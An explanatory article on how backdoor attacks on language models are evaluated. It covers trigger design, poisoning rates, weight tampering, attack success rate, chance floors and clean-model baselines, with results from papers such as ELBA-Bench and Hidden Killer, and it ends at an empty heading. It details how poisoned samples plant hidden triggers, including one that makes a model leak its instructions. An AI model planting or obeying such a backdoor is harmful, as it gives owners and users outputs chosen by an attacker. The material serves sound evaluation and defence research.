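# How backdoor attacks on language models are tested: sentiment, topic, summarisation, factual-statement and entity-extraction tasks

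## What is a backdoor attack, and what does a test of one report?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a feature the attacker chose in advance. Otherwise, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers call the feature the *trigger* and the output the *target output*. A trigger is often a rare word or a harmless-looking sentence. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also lists misspellings, sentence structures and writing styles as triggers. A target output can be a label, a word, a phrase or a kind of answer.

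An attacker might target a model that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". To make certain positive reviews come back as negative, the attacker chooses "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" as the trigger and "negative" as the target output. The model appears to work normally when its owner tries it on ordinary reviews, but it labels a glowing review "negative" if the trigger appears somewhere in the middle. A person reading the review would probably overlook the sentence because it expresses no opinion of the film.

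The trigger sentence comes from *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019), where the attack ran in the other direction and turned negative reviews positive. Dai and Chen took 10,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, added the trigger to some of the negative ones, changed their labels to "positive", and trained a small neural network on the full set. A training example that pairs a triggered input with the target output is a *poisoned sample*. With 100 poisoned samples and a fifteen-word version of the sentence, the network classified about 95% of triggered test reviews as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 84.4%, compared with 84.5% for a network trained only on clean data.

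### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or tampering with the model itself. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anybody can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text.

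The other route exploits the habit of downloading a finished model and building on it. An attacker can alter a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does) and upload the result. Some attackers retrain the model on poisoned samples, while others use *model editing*, which directly changes a few weights to alter one specific association.

A backdoor involves tampering with the model, unlike *evasion*, in which an attacker crafts an input to fool an unaltered model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a forbidden word drawn in ASCII art, which gets a chatbot to provide information it refuses to give when the word is in plain text. NIST uses *poisoning* for attacks during training. The difference matters for measurement because some sentences will push an unaltered model towards the target output too. To attribute a result to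 the backdoor, a tester therefore needs the *clean-model baseline*, which is the success rate on the same triggered inputs for a model with no backdoor.

### Three numbers

Most tests report an *attack success rate* (ASR) and some measure of *clean performance*, and the more careful ones add a *false trigger rate*. The first is a simple proportion:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

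*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) puts the same thing in symbols. Let $x$ be a clean input, $\tau(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, $F'$ the backdoored model and $y^{\text{atk}}(x)$ the target output. Over $N$ inputs,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[F'(\tau(x)) = y^{\text{atk}}(x)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they don't. The target is a function of $x$ because it can change from one input to the next. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, works through a case of this. The trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and it makes the model agree with whatever answer the user has suggested. If the user thinks that the capital of Peru is Quito, the target output is Quito.

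Scoring an answer requires deciding what counts as a match. When the model writes a sentence instead of a bare label, *BadTemplate* (2026) counts a classification as correct if the right label appears anywhere in the answer. This rule would also match "negative" in "this is not a negative review". Summaries and other free text need more complex scoring.

Clean performance is the model's score on inputs without the trigger, in whatever metric the task normally uses. For classification that metric is accuracy:

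$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly}}{\text{all inputs without the trigger}}$$

An attacker cares about clean accuracy as much as the owner does. Khilar points out that an attack with a high attack success rate (ASR) is of little use if it ruins clean accuracy, because the owner would notice.

The false trigger rate covers a different accident, in which the backdoor goes off when it should stay quiet:

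$$\text{False trigger rate} = \frac{\text{inputs without the full trigger on which the target output appears anyway}}{\text{all inputs tested without the full trigger}}$$

Papers apply this formula in two ways, and the results are not comparable. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed the measure for near misses. They insert a piece of the trigger sentence into test inputs whose correct label is not the target, and count how often the model outputs the target label. The rate for the whole trigger is the average over several pieces. They insert the pieces because a test set may contain very few reviews that use a given phrase, even if the phrase is common in daily life.

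In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead compute the ASR on clean inputs, with no part of the trigger added. This measures how often the backdoor fires on ordinary text, and it's an easier test to pass. The results need some care in classification, because the target label is the right answer for many clean inputs.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) takes the ordinary-text approach at a larger scale, with 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones for each set-up. One-word triggers set off the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of the general queries, depending on the model, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. Souly and colleagues test triggers that look similar to the real one and report the share of cases in which the backdoor correctly stayed inactive. They call this near-trigger accuracy, and a high value is good for the attacker.

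### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains 200 made-up reviews, 100 positive and 100 negative, and the backdoor described at the start has "negative" as its target output. The tester runs the model three times.

1. All 200 reviews go in unchanged. The model labels 91 of the positive and 91 of the negative reviews correctly, so clean accuracy is 182/200, or 91%.
2. The tester adds the full trigger sentence to the 100 positive reviews, and 96 of them come back "negative". The ASR is 96/100, or 96%. The negative reviews stay out of this run, since "negative" would be the right answer for them with or without a backdoor. (Some papers call this stricter count the *label flip rate*.)
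3. The tester adds only "I watched this movie" to the same 100 positive reviews, and 70 come back "negative". The false trigger rate, in the near-miss sense, is 70/100, or 70%.

Here is that model beside three others that contain no backdoor at all:

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 96% | 91% | 70% |
| Ordinary model, never attacked | 8% | 92% | 8% |
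| Model that always answers "negative" | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Model that always answers "positive" | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The model with the perfect ASR ignores its input, as its clean accuracy of 50% shows. Clean accuracy alone is no better as a guide, because the model that nobody attacked scores highest. The false trigger rate alone is also a poor guide, because it is lowest for a model that never outputs "negative". The ordinary model misclassifies 8 of the 100 positive reviews whatever neutral sentence the tester adds, so its ASR of 8% is the clean-model baseline. The backdoor therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the 96% ASR.

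A backdoor can have a high attack success rate (ASR) and good clean accuracy but still be easy to trigger by accident. At a false trigger rate of 70%, for example, many honest reviewers would activate the backdoor unintentionally, and their complaints might well expose it.

Real figures can be worse than the invented ones. Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, and tested it on IMDB reviews. Their trigger was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The attack looked nearly flawless on the two usual measures, with an attack success rate of 96.0% and a clean accuracy of 93.4%, against 93.5% for an unaltered model. They then tested shorter versions of the trigger. "I have watched this movie with my friends" produced the target label 94.4% of the time, "I have watched this movie last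 weekend" 92.7%, and "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" only 39.6%. In the unaltered model, none of these sentences produced it more than 7% of the time. BERT had learned to respond to something closer to any mention of watching this movie than to the attacker's exact sentence.

### Tasks, prompts and tuning

Labelling film reviews is a *classification* task (some papers say discriminative), meaning that the answer is one of a fixed list of labels. In a *generation* (or generative) task, the model writes text, and many different outputs would be acceptable. For example, two people will summarise the same article differently, and both summaries may be fine.

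Test designers must also choose how to give the model its task. The older way is *fine-tuning*, which takes a model already trained on a large body of text and adjusts its weights by training it further on examples of one task. Yang and colleagues did this with BERT, and the resulting model can only sort reviews. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on a wide range of instructions paired with suitable responses. It is one of the steps that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, which can then attempt a new task from a description alone.

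The prompt describes the task to the model. A *zero-shot* prompt contains an instruction and the input, for example a request to say whether a review is positive or negative, followed by the review. A *few-shot* prompt adds a handful of correctly labelled reviews before the one the model must judge. A prompted model writes words, so the tester must also decide which word stands for each class. This is called the *label word* or, in many papers, the verbaliser. If "Negative" stands for the negative class, an attacker who targets that class wants the model to write "Negative".

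An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the prompt format used in the test, because the format affects how far the result generalises. A backdoor in a fine-tuned review classifier only has to work on reviews in the one format the classifier accepts, while a backdoor in an assistant has to work however the user words the prompt.

### The five datasets

Qiu and colleagues tested one attack on five public datasets, two for classification and three for generation. Language researchers built four of them to measure ordinary skills, and the fifth, a collection of factual statements called CounterFact, to test methods of editing the facts a model has stored. None was built for security research, but researchers who study attacks use all five because they include the correct answers needed to measure clean performance.

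The two classification datasets, SST-2 and AG News, contain short texts, averaging about 20 and 40 words respectively in the samples *BadTemplate* uses. The generation tasks are summarising news (CNN/DailyMail), answering factual questions (CounterFact) and picking out the names in a news text (CoNLL-2003).

| Dataset | What goes in | What comes out | Usual clean metric | A typical target output |
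|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | "Positive" or "negative" | Accuracy | "Negative", whatever the review |
| AG News | A short news item | World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech | Accuracy | One fixed topic, such as Sports |
| CNN/DailyMail | A news article | A summary of a few sentences | ROUGE | A summary with a planted phrase in it |
| CounterFact | A question or unfinished statement about a fact | The missing fact | Exact match | A false answer that the attacker chose |
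| CoNLL-2003 | News text from Reuters | The people, places, organisations and other names in it | F1, sometimes accuracy | Planted text in place of the names |

*ROUGE* measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Exact match* is the share of answers identical to the stored answer. *F1* combines the share of names in the text that the model found and the share of names it reported that were right into one score.

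The last column lists common choices, but an attacker can choose others. Qiu and colleagues used planted text about dangerous subjects as the target on all five datasets, including the two classification datasets. Their backdoored model could label a film review and then add unrequested text about terrorist organisations. On SST-2, such a triggered answer can contain the correct label and still count as a successful attack, which is impossible when the target is the wrong label.

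## Why are attacks tested on both classification and generation?

Test sets mix sentiment, topics, summaries, facts and names because researchers adopted classification and generation tasks at different times. They began with classification because they borrowed the idea of a backdoor from image recognition, where models sort pictures into classes. They added generation when they turned their attention to models that write text, but they still rely more on classification.

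### From images to film reviews

Most backdoor research concerned images when Dai and Chen attacked their film-review classifier in 2019. An earlier team had used one white pixel in the corner of a picture to make a model misclassify handwritten digits, and had made a road-sign classifier label stop signs as speed limits. In both cases, the attacker adds something small to the input to get a wrong label, and film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" allow the same experiment in text. Dai and Chen also had practical targets in mind, such as getting a malicious review classified as praise or a spam email past a filter.

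Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, chose classification, as earlier attacks had. They ran all their experiments on IMDB reviews, with two labels, and on Amazon reviews and the film sentences of SST-5, with five labels each. They worried that a trigger could change the meaning of a text more easily than that of an image. An attacker can mark the corner of a photograph without changing what it shows, because the corner usually holds little information, but adding one "not" to a text can reverse its meaning. They therefore required a triggered review to keep its sentiment for a human reader. Sentiment labels make that requirement easy to state, because the correct label is the same before and after the trigger is added.

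Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) introduced SST-2 to backdoor testing in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, where they also tested attacks on filters for offensive language and spam. Their attacker tampers with a general model and uploads it, and the victim then fine-tunes it on data the attacker may never see. They argued that the attacker can usually find similar data, since many tasks have public benchmark datasets. To test this, they poisoned BERT using IMDB reviews, then fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 sentences. With their method, the model labelled 99.8% of negative sentences containing the trigger as positive, compared with 14.5% for a simpler earlier method and 4.2% for a model with no backdoor. The simpler method reached 100% when Yelp or Amazon reviews replaced the IMDB reviews. This kind of experiment needs at least two datasets with the same task and labels, and many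 such datasets exist for sentiment.

Later papers copied this choice of data. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) pairs SST-2 with IMDB, and the Enron emails with another spam dataset, Lingspam. It measures the label flip rate, as Kurita and colleagues did, and includes their method among those it compares with its own. A team with a new attack has little choice but to reuse the data, because its results are easier to compare with earlier ones when the datasets are the same.

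In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) criticised papers for mixing up different situations, such as an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset and one who releases a poisoned model. Their software, OpenBackdoor, reproduces 12 attacks and 5 defences so that anybody can compare them under the same conditions. Their benchmark uses six datasets, all for classification: two for sentiment, two for toxic language, one for spam, and AG News for topics. AG News is the largest and the only one with more than two labels.

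### Why researchers stayed with it

Classification is easy to score and takes little computing. A program compares the model's label with the target label, so nobody has to decide whether a paraphrase counts. The training data can also be small, which makes it practical to run many experiments. Cui and colleagues use a version of SST-2 with 6,920 training sentences, which average 19 words each. In one experiment they tested 144 combinations of four attacks, three datasets, four nonzero shares of poisoned samples and three rules for choosing which samples to poison. Testing the same combinations on a translation dataset with millions of sentence pairs would need far more computing.

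*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey, found that most research on both attacks and defences focuses on text classification. Its table of representative papers lists dozens for sentiment and more than 20 attacks for AG News and similar datasets. It lists five attacks and no defences for summarisation, and three attacks and two defences for the CoNLL-2003 named-entity task. Because the table includes only selected examples, the counts are only a rough guide to the whole field.

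*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers selected from a keyword search. Many of them demonstrate attacks on sentiment analysis and other classification tasks because, according to the review, many language model benchmarks are of this kind. The review lists 26 of the 65 papers under "unique tasks", which include writing code and generating images. Its categories overlap, so subtracting 26 from 65 does not give the number of classification papers.

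Cheng and colleagues tentatively offer a different explanation for the imbalance, that a model may learn the link between trigger and target output more easily when the target is a label. This is plausible because a sentiment classifier only has to connect the trigger with one of two answers it already gives, while a translation model has to produce a particular foreign sentence and still translate the rest. If the explanation is right, a high attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 is weak evidence of how the same attack would do on longer outputs. But convenience would produce the same imbalance in the literature even if both kinds of target were equally easy to learn.

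### First tests on generated text

In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested attacks on toxic comment detection (a classification task), question answering and text completion. They tested several kinds of task because developers fine-tune the same general model for many uses, so a backdoor in it could end up in quite different products.

This forced them to define success separately for each task. For the comment filter, the attacker succeeds if a triggered comment comes back as "non-toxic". For text completion, success could mean that the continuation contains racist or discriminatory language, which is a matter of degree. They therefore allowed a score anywhere between 0 and 1. Fendley and colleagues later built this into a general definition of the ASR. A scoring rule $s$ replaces the test for an exact match:

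$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} s\left(F'(\tau(x))\right), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

For a fixed target label, $s$ is always 0 or 1, so the formula gives the usual proportion of successful attacks. With a graded score, an ASR of 60% could mean either that six outputs in ten are as toxic as possible and the rest are harmless, or that every output is moderately toxic.

Text completion also changes who supplies the trigger. An attacker who wants a hateful comment to pass a filter writes the comment and can include an odd word as the trigger. In text completion, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an ordinary user writes the prompt and the attacker can't control it, so the trigger has to be something people might write anyway. Zhang and colleagues used combinations of ordinary words, intending the backdoor to activate only when, for example, two chosen words both appeared. When they trained a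 model only on sentences containing both words, either word alone often activated the backdoor, so they had to add training examples with just one of the words and a normal output.

*BadNL* covered only sentiment in its first version. Chen and colleagues added English-to-German translation before publishing the final version in December 2021, to show that their triggers worked beyond classification. They fine-tuned a translation model on about 4.6 million sentence pairs and poisoned between 0.1% and 1% of them. The model was meant to add a fixed German phrase to an otherwise normal translation, and they counted an attack as successful only if the whole phrase appeared. They measured performance on clean inputs with *BLEU*, which measures how many words and word sequences a translation shares with a human translation.

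Three of the four trigger types reached an attack success rate above 90%, and BLEU fell by less than 0.2 points from the clean model's score of about 29. The fourth, which replaces a word with a rare synonym, reached only 73%, although it had exceeded 90% on sentiment classification at the same position in the text.

That gap seems to support Cheng and colleagues' idea that labels are easier to learn, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to settle it. They used different models, and the main sentiment tests included a poisoned copy of every training review, whereas the translation tests poisoned at most one pair in a hundred. Three triggers still worked well in translation despite the low poisoning rate. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which made models write gibberish after 250 poisoned documents, also suggests that some generated outputs are fairly easy to teach.

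Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, described their work as a first step in studying backdoors in generation, although Zhang and colleagues had tested text completion the year before. Sun and colleagues compared translation with dialogue and saw a difference that one generation task alone would not have revealed. The possible outputs in translation all mean roughly the same thing, whereas good replies to one remark in dialogue can have nothing in common.

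The translation attack could use a single malicious output throughout, but the dialogue attack was meant to produce varied insults that fitted the conversation. These insults came from film subtitles, where some remarks had received both an offensive reply and an inoffensive one. The offensive reply became the target output when the trigger was present. The training data contained 134,436 different malicious replies, and the 2,000 triggered test inputs had 1,831 different ones between them.

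For both translation and dialogue, BLEU was used to compare the model's output with the stored malicious text. This is reasonable for translation, where only one malicious text exists. In dialogue, a model could respond to the trigger with an insult that shares no words with the stored one. The attack would have succeeded, but its score would be close to zero.

The same difference affected Sun and colleagues' defences. In translation, a trigger can be found by deleting each input word in turn and checking whether the output's meaning changes sharply, since losing one ordinary word should change it only modestly. In dialogue, a tiny change to the input can produce an entirely different reply even without a backdoor. They therefore proposed a second method, which checks how likely the input is given the output, and it worked on both tasks.

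### One model, many tasks

These early tests showed that backdoors in generation were possible. A stronger reason for mixed test sets is that a single model now does many tasks, and a result on one may not hold for the others. The best example in Cui and colleagues' benchmark comes from NeuBA and POR, two versions of BERT that other researchers had poisoned and released. The attackers had planted these backdoors without knowing what task the model would be used for. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four clean datasets, inserted the triggers and averaged the results over five runs.

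| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average length in words | ASR, NeuBA | ASR, POR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 6,920 | 19 | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| HSOL | Hate speech | 5,823 | 14 | 79.8% | 11.2% |
| AG News | Topic | 108,000 | 38 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Lingspam | Spam | 2,604 | 695 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Clean accuracy was above 90% in every case. NeuBA would have looked like a serious threat if tested only on SST-2, but harmless if tested only on AG News.

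Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to the large training set of AG News, which may overwrite the backdoor, and to the length of the Lingspam emails. Their data are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the four datasets also differ in many other ways. Length probably matters. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word in each SST-2 sentence but 30 in each Enron email. When Cui and colleagues used three triggers per text, POR's ASR rose to 17.5% on Lingspam and 14.0% on AG News, while NeuBA's stayed below 3% on both.

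All four tasks are classification, though, so they support testing on several datasets but not testing on generation. The reason to test generation is that when a model answers questions and writes summaries, an attacker can do harm mostly through the text it writes. Fendley and colleagues found that the field's vocabulary was out of date. Researchers used to call an attack "targeted" if it aimed for a particular wrong label and "untargeted" if any wrong label would do, but neither word describes an attack that adds a political slant to a summary. Clean accuracy is also a poor fit for generation, because a summary is not simply right or wrong.

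Some defences also apply only to models that assign labels. Neural Cleanse, for example, measures the smallest change that pushes inputs from one class into another, and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. Fendley and colleagues note that this measurement has no obvious meaning for a model that writes code, which has no classes. Success against classification backdoors therefore cannot show that such a defence would protect a general assistant.

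Side effects also need checking on more than one task. A developer who fine-tunes BERT to sort reviews can measure the main damage with one number. But if somebody edits an assistant's weights to plant a backdoor, its summaries could get worse while its accuracy on film reviews holds steady. Qiu and colleagues use five datasets, so they can look for both lower accuracy and worse summaries, although five tasks are still a small sample of what an assistant does.

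### What labels can and cannot show

Classification is still used to test attacks. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) starts with it because it gives an objective measure of success. The backdoor in this study needs no added words and fires when the input reaches a certain length. The basic tests used AG News, MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), and the ASR was above 99% on all three. Clean accuracy hardly changed on AG News and MNLI but fell by about 5.6 percentage points on MMLU, so side effects can differ even among tests with fixed answers.

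The fixed labels were most useful for testing what the model was reacting to. In one experiment, the researchers used a model with a backdoor meant to make it label any news item of 90 or more tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) "World". When they gave it items of 30 to 60 tokens, it labelled 24.2% of them "World", about the share that really were world news. They then left the text alone and changed the numbers that give each token's position. Adding 40 or 80 to every number made no difference, but doubling the gaps between the numbers raised the share to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The model was evidently responding to the distances between tokens. This experiment would be much harder to run on summaries, because each small change could alter the wording in ways unrelated to the backdoor.

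Labels have a weakness as attack targets, because the target label is always one that the model also gives for legitimate reasons. In the same experiment, a clean model had an "attack success rate" of 25% on AG News, because the target label, "World", is one of four topics and the count included genuine world news. The label flip rate avoids most of this problem. A planted German phrase hardly has it, since a translation model has no reason to add the phrase by chance. Toxic text is a less clear case, because clean models sometimes produce it too.

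A label also carries very little information. An attacker who controls it can choose only among two or four answers, so a classification test cannot show whether the same trigger could make a model deliver a specific message or give away a secret. Wen and colleagues moved on to generation for this reason. They trained a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions when the input was long enough. The poisoned samples contained ten sets of instructions, but the model also revealed instructions that were not among them. It had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given, which a test with a fixed list of answers could not have uncovered.

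The drawback of generation tests is that their scores are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both attacked translation between English and German. Chen and colleagues counted only outputs that contained the complete planted phrase, while Sun and colleagues measured how much the output overlapped with a malicious sentence. A model that produced half of the planted text every time would score zero under the first method but could get partial credit under the second.

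## When does a success rate on sentiment or topic classification mislead?

An attack that fails completely on a classification task can still have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% if the tester counts inputs whose correct label is already the target label. With two equal classes, those inputs make up half the test set. The clean model in Wen and colleagues' tests scored 25% on AG News for the same reason.

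### The chance floor

The *chance floor* is the ASR of an attack that has no effect. With $k$ classes of equal size it is about $1/k$, or 50% for two classes, 25% for four and 7.1% for fourteen. The model's accuracy makes no difference as long as it spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong labels. If its accuracy is $a$, it gives the target label to a share $a$ of the inputs in the target class and to a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all the others, so

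$$\text{floor} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot a + \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1-a}{k-1} = \frac{1}{k}$$

Classifiers confuse some labels more than others, and many test sets are unbalanced. If 80% of the messages in a spam test are legitimate and the target label is "legitimate", an attack that has no effect will still show a success rate of about 80%.

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) and *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) leave out test examples from the target class, so the ASR they report is a label flip rate. A failed attack then scores only $(1-a)/(k-1)$. For a model with 92% accuracy ($a = 0.92$), that is 8% with two classes ($k = 2$) and less than 3% with four.

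### A failed attack in ELBA-Bench

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) compares 12 attacks across 12 language models and 18 datasets, in more than 1,300 experiments. Seven of the attacks fine-tune the model by training a small set of added weights. The other five leave the weights unchanged and use poisoned examples, instructions or reference documents that the model reads along with the user's question. The benchmark also covers reasoning, question answering, harmful text and code, but a chance floor could matter for its classification results in particular.

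Four of the classification datasets appear together in one set of results. SST-2 and AG News are familiar by now. SMS contains text messages that are either spam or legitimate, and DBpedia contains short descriptions of things in 14 categories, such as companies. The target labels were "negative", "World", "legitimate" and "company" respectively, and the poisoning rate was 10%. These are the ASRs for Llama2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, with the chance floor for balanced classes in the top row:

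| Attack | Works through | Trigger | SST-2 (2 classes) | SMS (2) | AG News (4) | DBpedia (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance floor* | | | *50.0%* | *50.0%* | *25.0%* | *7.1%* |
| ICLAttack | Prompt | Sentence | 43.5% | 74.0% | 22.5% | 10.6% |
| DecodeTrust | Prompt | Word | 92.3% | 74.5% | 27.1% | 10.4% |
| BadChain | Prompt | Symbols | 69.8% | 52.5% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| IBA | Prompt | Rare word | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 50.4% |
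| BadNets | Fine-tuning | Rare word | 51.5% | 54.0% | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| TPLLM | Fine-tuning | Two sentences | 57.8% | 100% | 31.6% | 98.5% |
| CBA | Fine-tuning | Two separate words | 55.3% | 95.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| UBA | Fine-tuning | Short phrase | 81.5% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| VPI | Fine-tuning | Phrase in the instruction | 81.5% | 80.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GBTL | Fine-tuning | Word found by optimisation | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
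| ITBA | Fine-tuning | Whole instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BadNets, a text version of the early image attack that used a white pixel, probably failed on all four datasets. Its success rate is about half on film reviews, about a quarter on news and very low on DBpedia, but every figure is within about four points of chance. The rates probably fall as the number of classes rises because chance also falls, so they aren't good evidence that backdoors are harder to plant when there are more classes.

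That reading is an inference, because Liu and colleagues do not state whether they counted inputs from the target class, but their appendix supports it. The formula for the ASR averages over the whole triggered test set. The test sets for the ASR contain 400 inputs for SST-2, 400 for SMS, 800 for AG News and 1,400 for DBpedia, while those for the false trigger rate contain 200, 200, 600 and 1,300. If the classes are the same size, each difference is exactly one class. Apparently they removed the target class when testing for false triggers but kept it when computing the ASR.

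The percentages also fit the larger sets. The AG News figure, 27.38% before rounding, is 219 out of 800, and no whole number out of 600 gives it. On DBpedia, 7.93% is 111 out of 1,400, and no whole number out of 1,300 rounds to it. The larger sets could still consist entirely of inputs from other classes, but then it would be quite a coincidence that BadNets scored close to $1/k$ four times.

On SST-2, the model answered "negative" for 206 of the 400 triggered reviews, slightly above the floor. Ordinary mistakes are enough to explain the excess. The model made 25 mistakes on the clean versions of the reviews. If it made 26 on the triggered versions, labelling 16 positive reviews "negative" and 10 negative reviews "positive", it would give 206 "negative" answers even if the backdoor had no effect.

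On SST-2, BadNets scored between 45.0% and 54.5% on all five open models with full results, as one would expect if it failed every time. But it reached 100% with Mistral-7B on DBpedia, which has 14 classes, and 100% with the larger Llama2-13B-Chat on AG News. The floor explains the failures on Llama2-7B-Chat, but a rare word can work as a trigger in other models.

### Removing the floor

An ASR of 60% means something quite different with two classes than with fourteen. With 400 reviews, half of them negative, it corresponds to 240 "negative" answers. If all 200 negative reviews kept their correct label, the other 40 answers came from positive reviews, so the attack changed 40 of 200, or 20%. With 1,400 texts in 14 equal classes, 60% corresponds to 840 target answers. Only 100 of those belong to the target class, and the attack changed 740 of the other 1,300 texts, or about 57%. The general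 formula is

$$\text{corrected ASR} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The corrected rate is zero for an attack that scores exactly the chance floor and 100% for one that always works. For BadNets on Llama2-7B-Chat, it is 3% on SST-2, 8% on SMS, 3% on AG News and 1% on DBpedia. The correction assumes that the trigger never pushes a target-class input towards another label. It also magnifies noise, since with two classes each raw percentage point becomes two. ICLAttack's corrected rate on SST-2 is −13%, which cannot be a real success rate. The model labelled fewer than half of the triggered reviews "negative", so 50% was not quite the right floor.

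Averages over several datasets have the same problem. Liu and colleagues rank models by average raw ASR and conclude that Mistral-7B is the most vulnerable, at 82.2%, but an attack that failed on all four datasets above would still average 33%. The average also gives the datasets unequal weight, because a ten-point rise in the corrected ASR adds five points to the raw figure on SST-2 but about nine on DBpedia.

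This kind of correction does not help when the model no longer distinguishes between the classes. On SMS, CBA gave Llama2-13B-Chat an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 50.0%, the same scores as the always-"negative" model in the earlier worked example. GBTL, UBA and VPI also reached 100% ASR here, with clean accuracy between 50% and 58%. Excluding legitimate messages would not have lowered any of these ASRs.

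### Triggers that work without a backdoor

The success rate expected by chance depends on which inputs the tester counts. The trigger itself can also make an untampered model misclassify the text. This effect is small when the trigger is an inserted word, but it can be larger in attacks that rewrite the whole text.

*Hidden Killer* introduced one of these, the *syntactic trigger*. Filters easily catch rare words and out-of-place sentences, so the attack uses an unusual sentence structure instead. A paraphrasing program rewrites each input so that it begins with a subordinate clause. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a *style trigger*, which rewrites the input in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets. Both attacks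 reached ASRs above 90% in most tests. They depend on the assumption that rewriting a text leaves its correct label unchanged.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, checked how much of this success came from the backdoor. They trained one model on partly poisoned data and another on clean data, to serve as the clean-model baseline. They proposed reporting the gap between the two models' scores, which they call the *attack success rate difference* (ASRD):

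$$\text{ASRD} = \left|\text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

These are their results for BERT. For the style trigger, the table shows only the Bible version. (OLID is a dataset of offensive language.)

| Trigger | Dataset | Clean-model baseline | ASR, backdoored model | ASRD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | SST-2 | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Inserted rare word | OLID | 8.2% | 100% | 91.8 |
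| Syntactic | SST-2 | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Syntactic | OLID | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
| Syntactic | AG News | 6.0% | 94.1% | 88.1 |
| Bible style | SST-2 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Bible style | Hate speech | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |
| Bible style | AG News | 83.3% | 97.6% | 14.4 |

The other three styles gave baselines of 79% to 85% on SST-2 and 89% to 91% on hate speech. The backdoor might therefore account for only a few points of a style attack's success rate, even when that rate is above 90%. For an inserted word, the baseline is close to the expected error rate of an ordinary classifier.

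How often a clean model gives the target label depends on both the task and the model. With the syntactic trigger, clean BERT gave the target label on a quarter of the SST-2 inputs but on only 6% of the AG News ones. The number of labels can explain only part of this difference. With two labels, every mistake on a negative review produces "positive", whereas a misread sports story could end up in any of three wrong topics, but OLID also has two labels and its baseline was the lowest of the three. Perhaps a paraphrase easily loses the one or two words that carry a reviewer's opinion, while an insult usually survives it. An LSTM, an older and simpler kind of network, gave the target label on 47.6% of the SST-2 inputs.

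Researchers still use these triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a defence against inserted words, inserted phrases and the syntactic trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives the style attack's raw ASR as above 90%.

### Why would a clean model give the target output?

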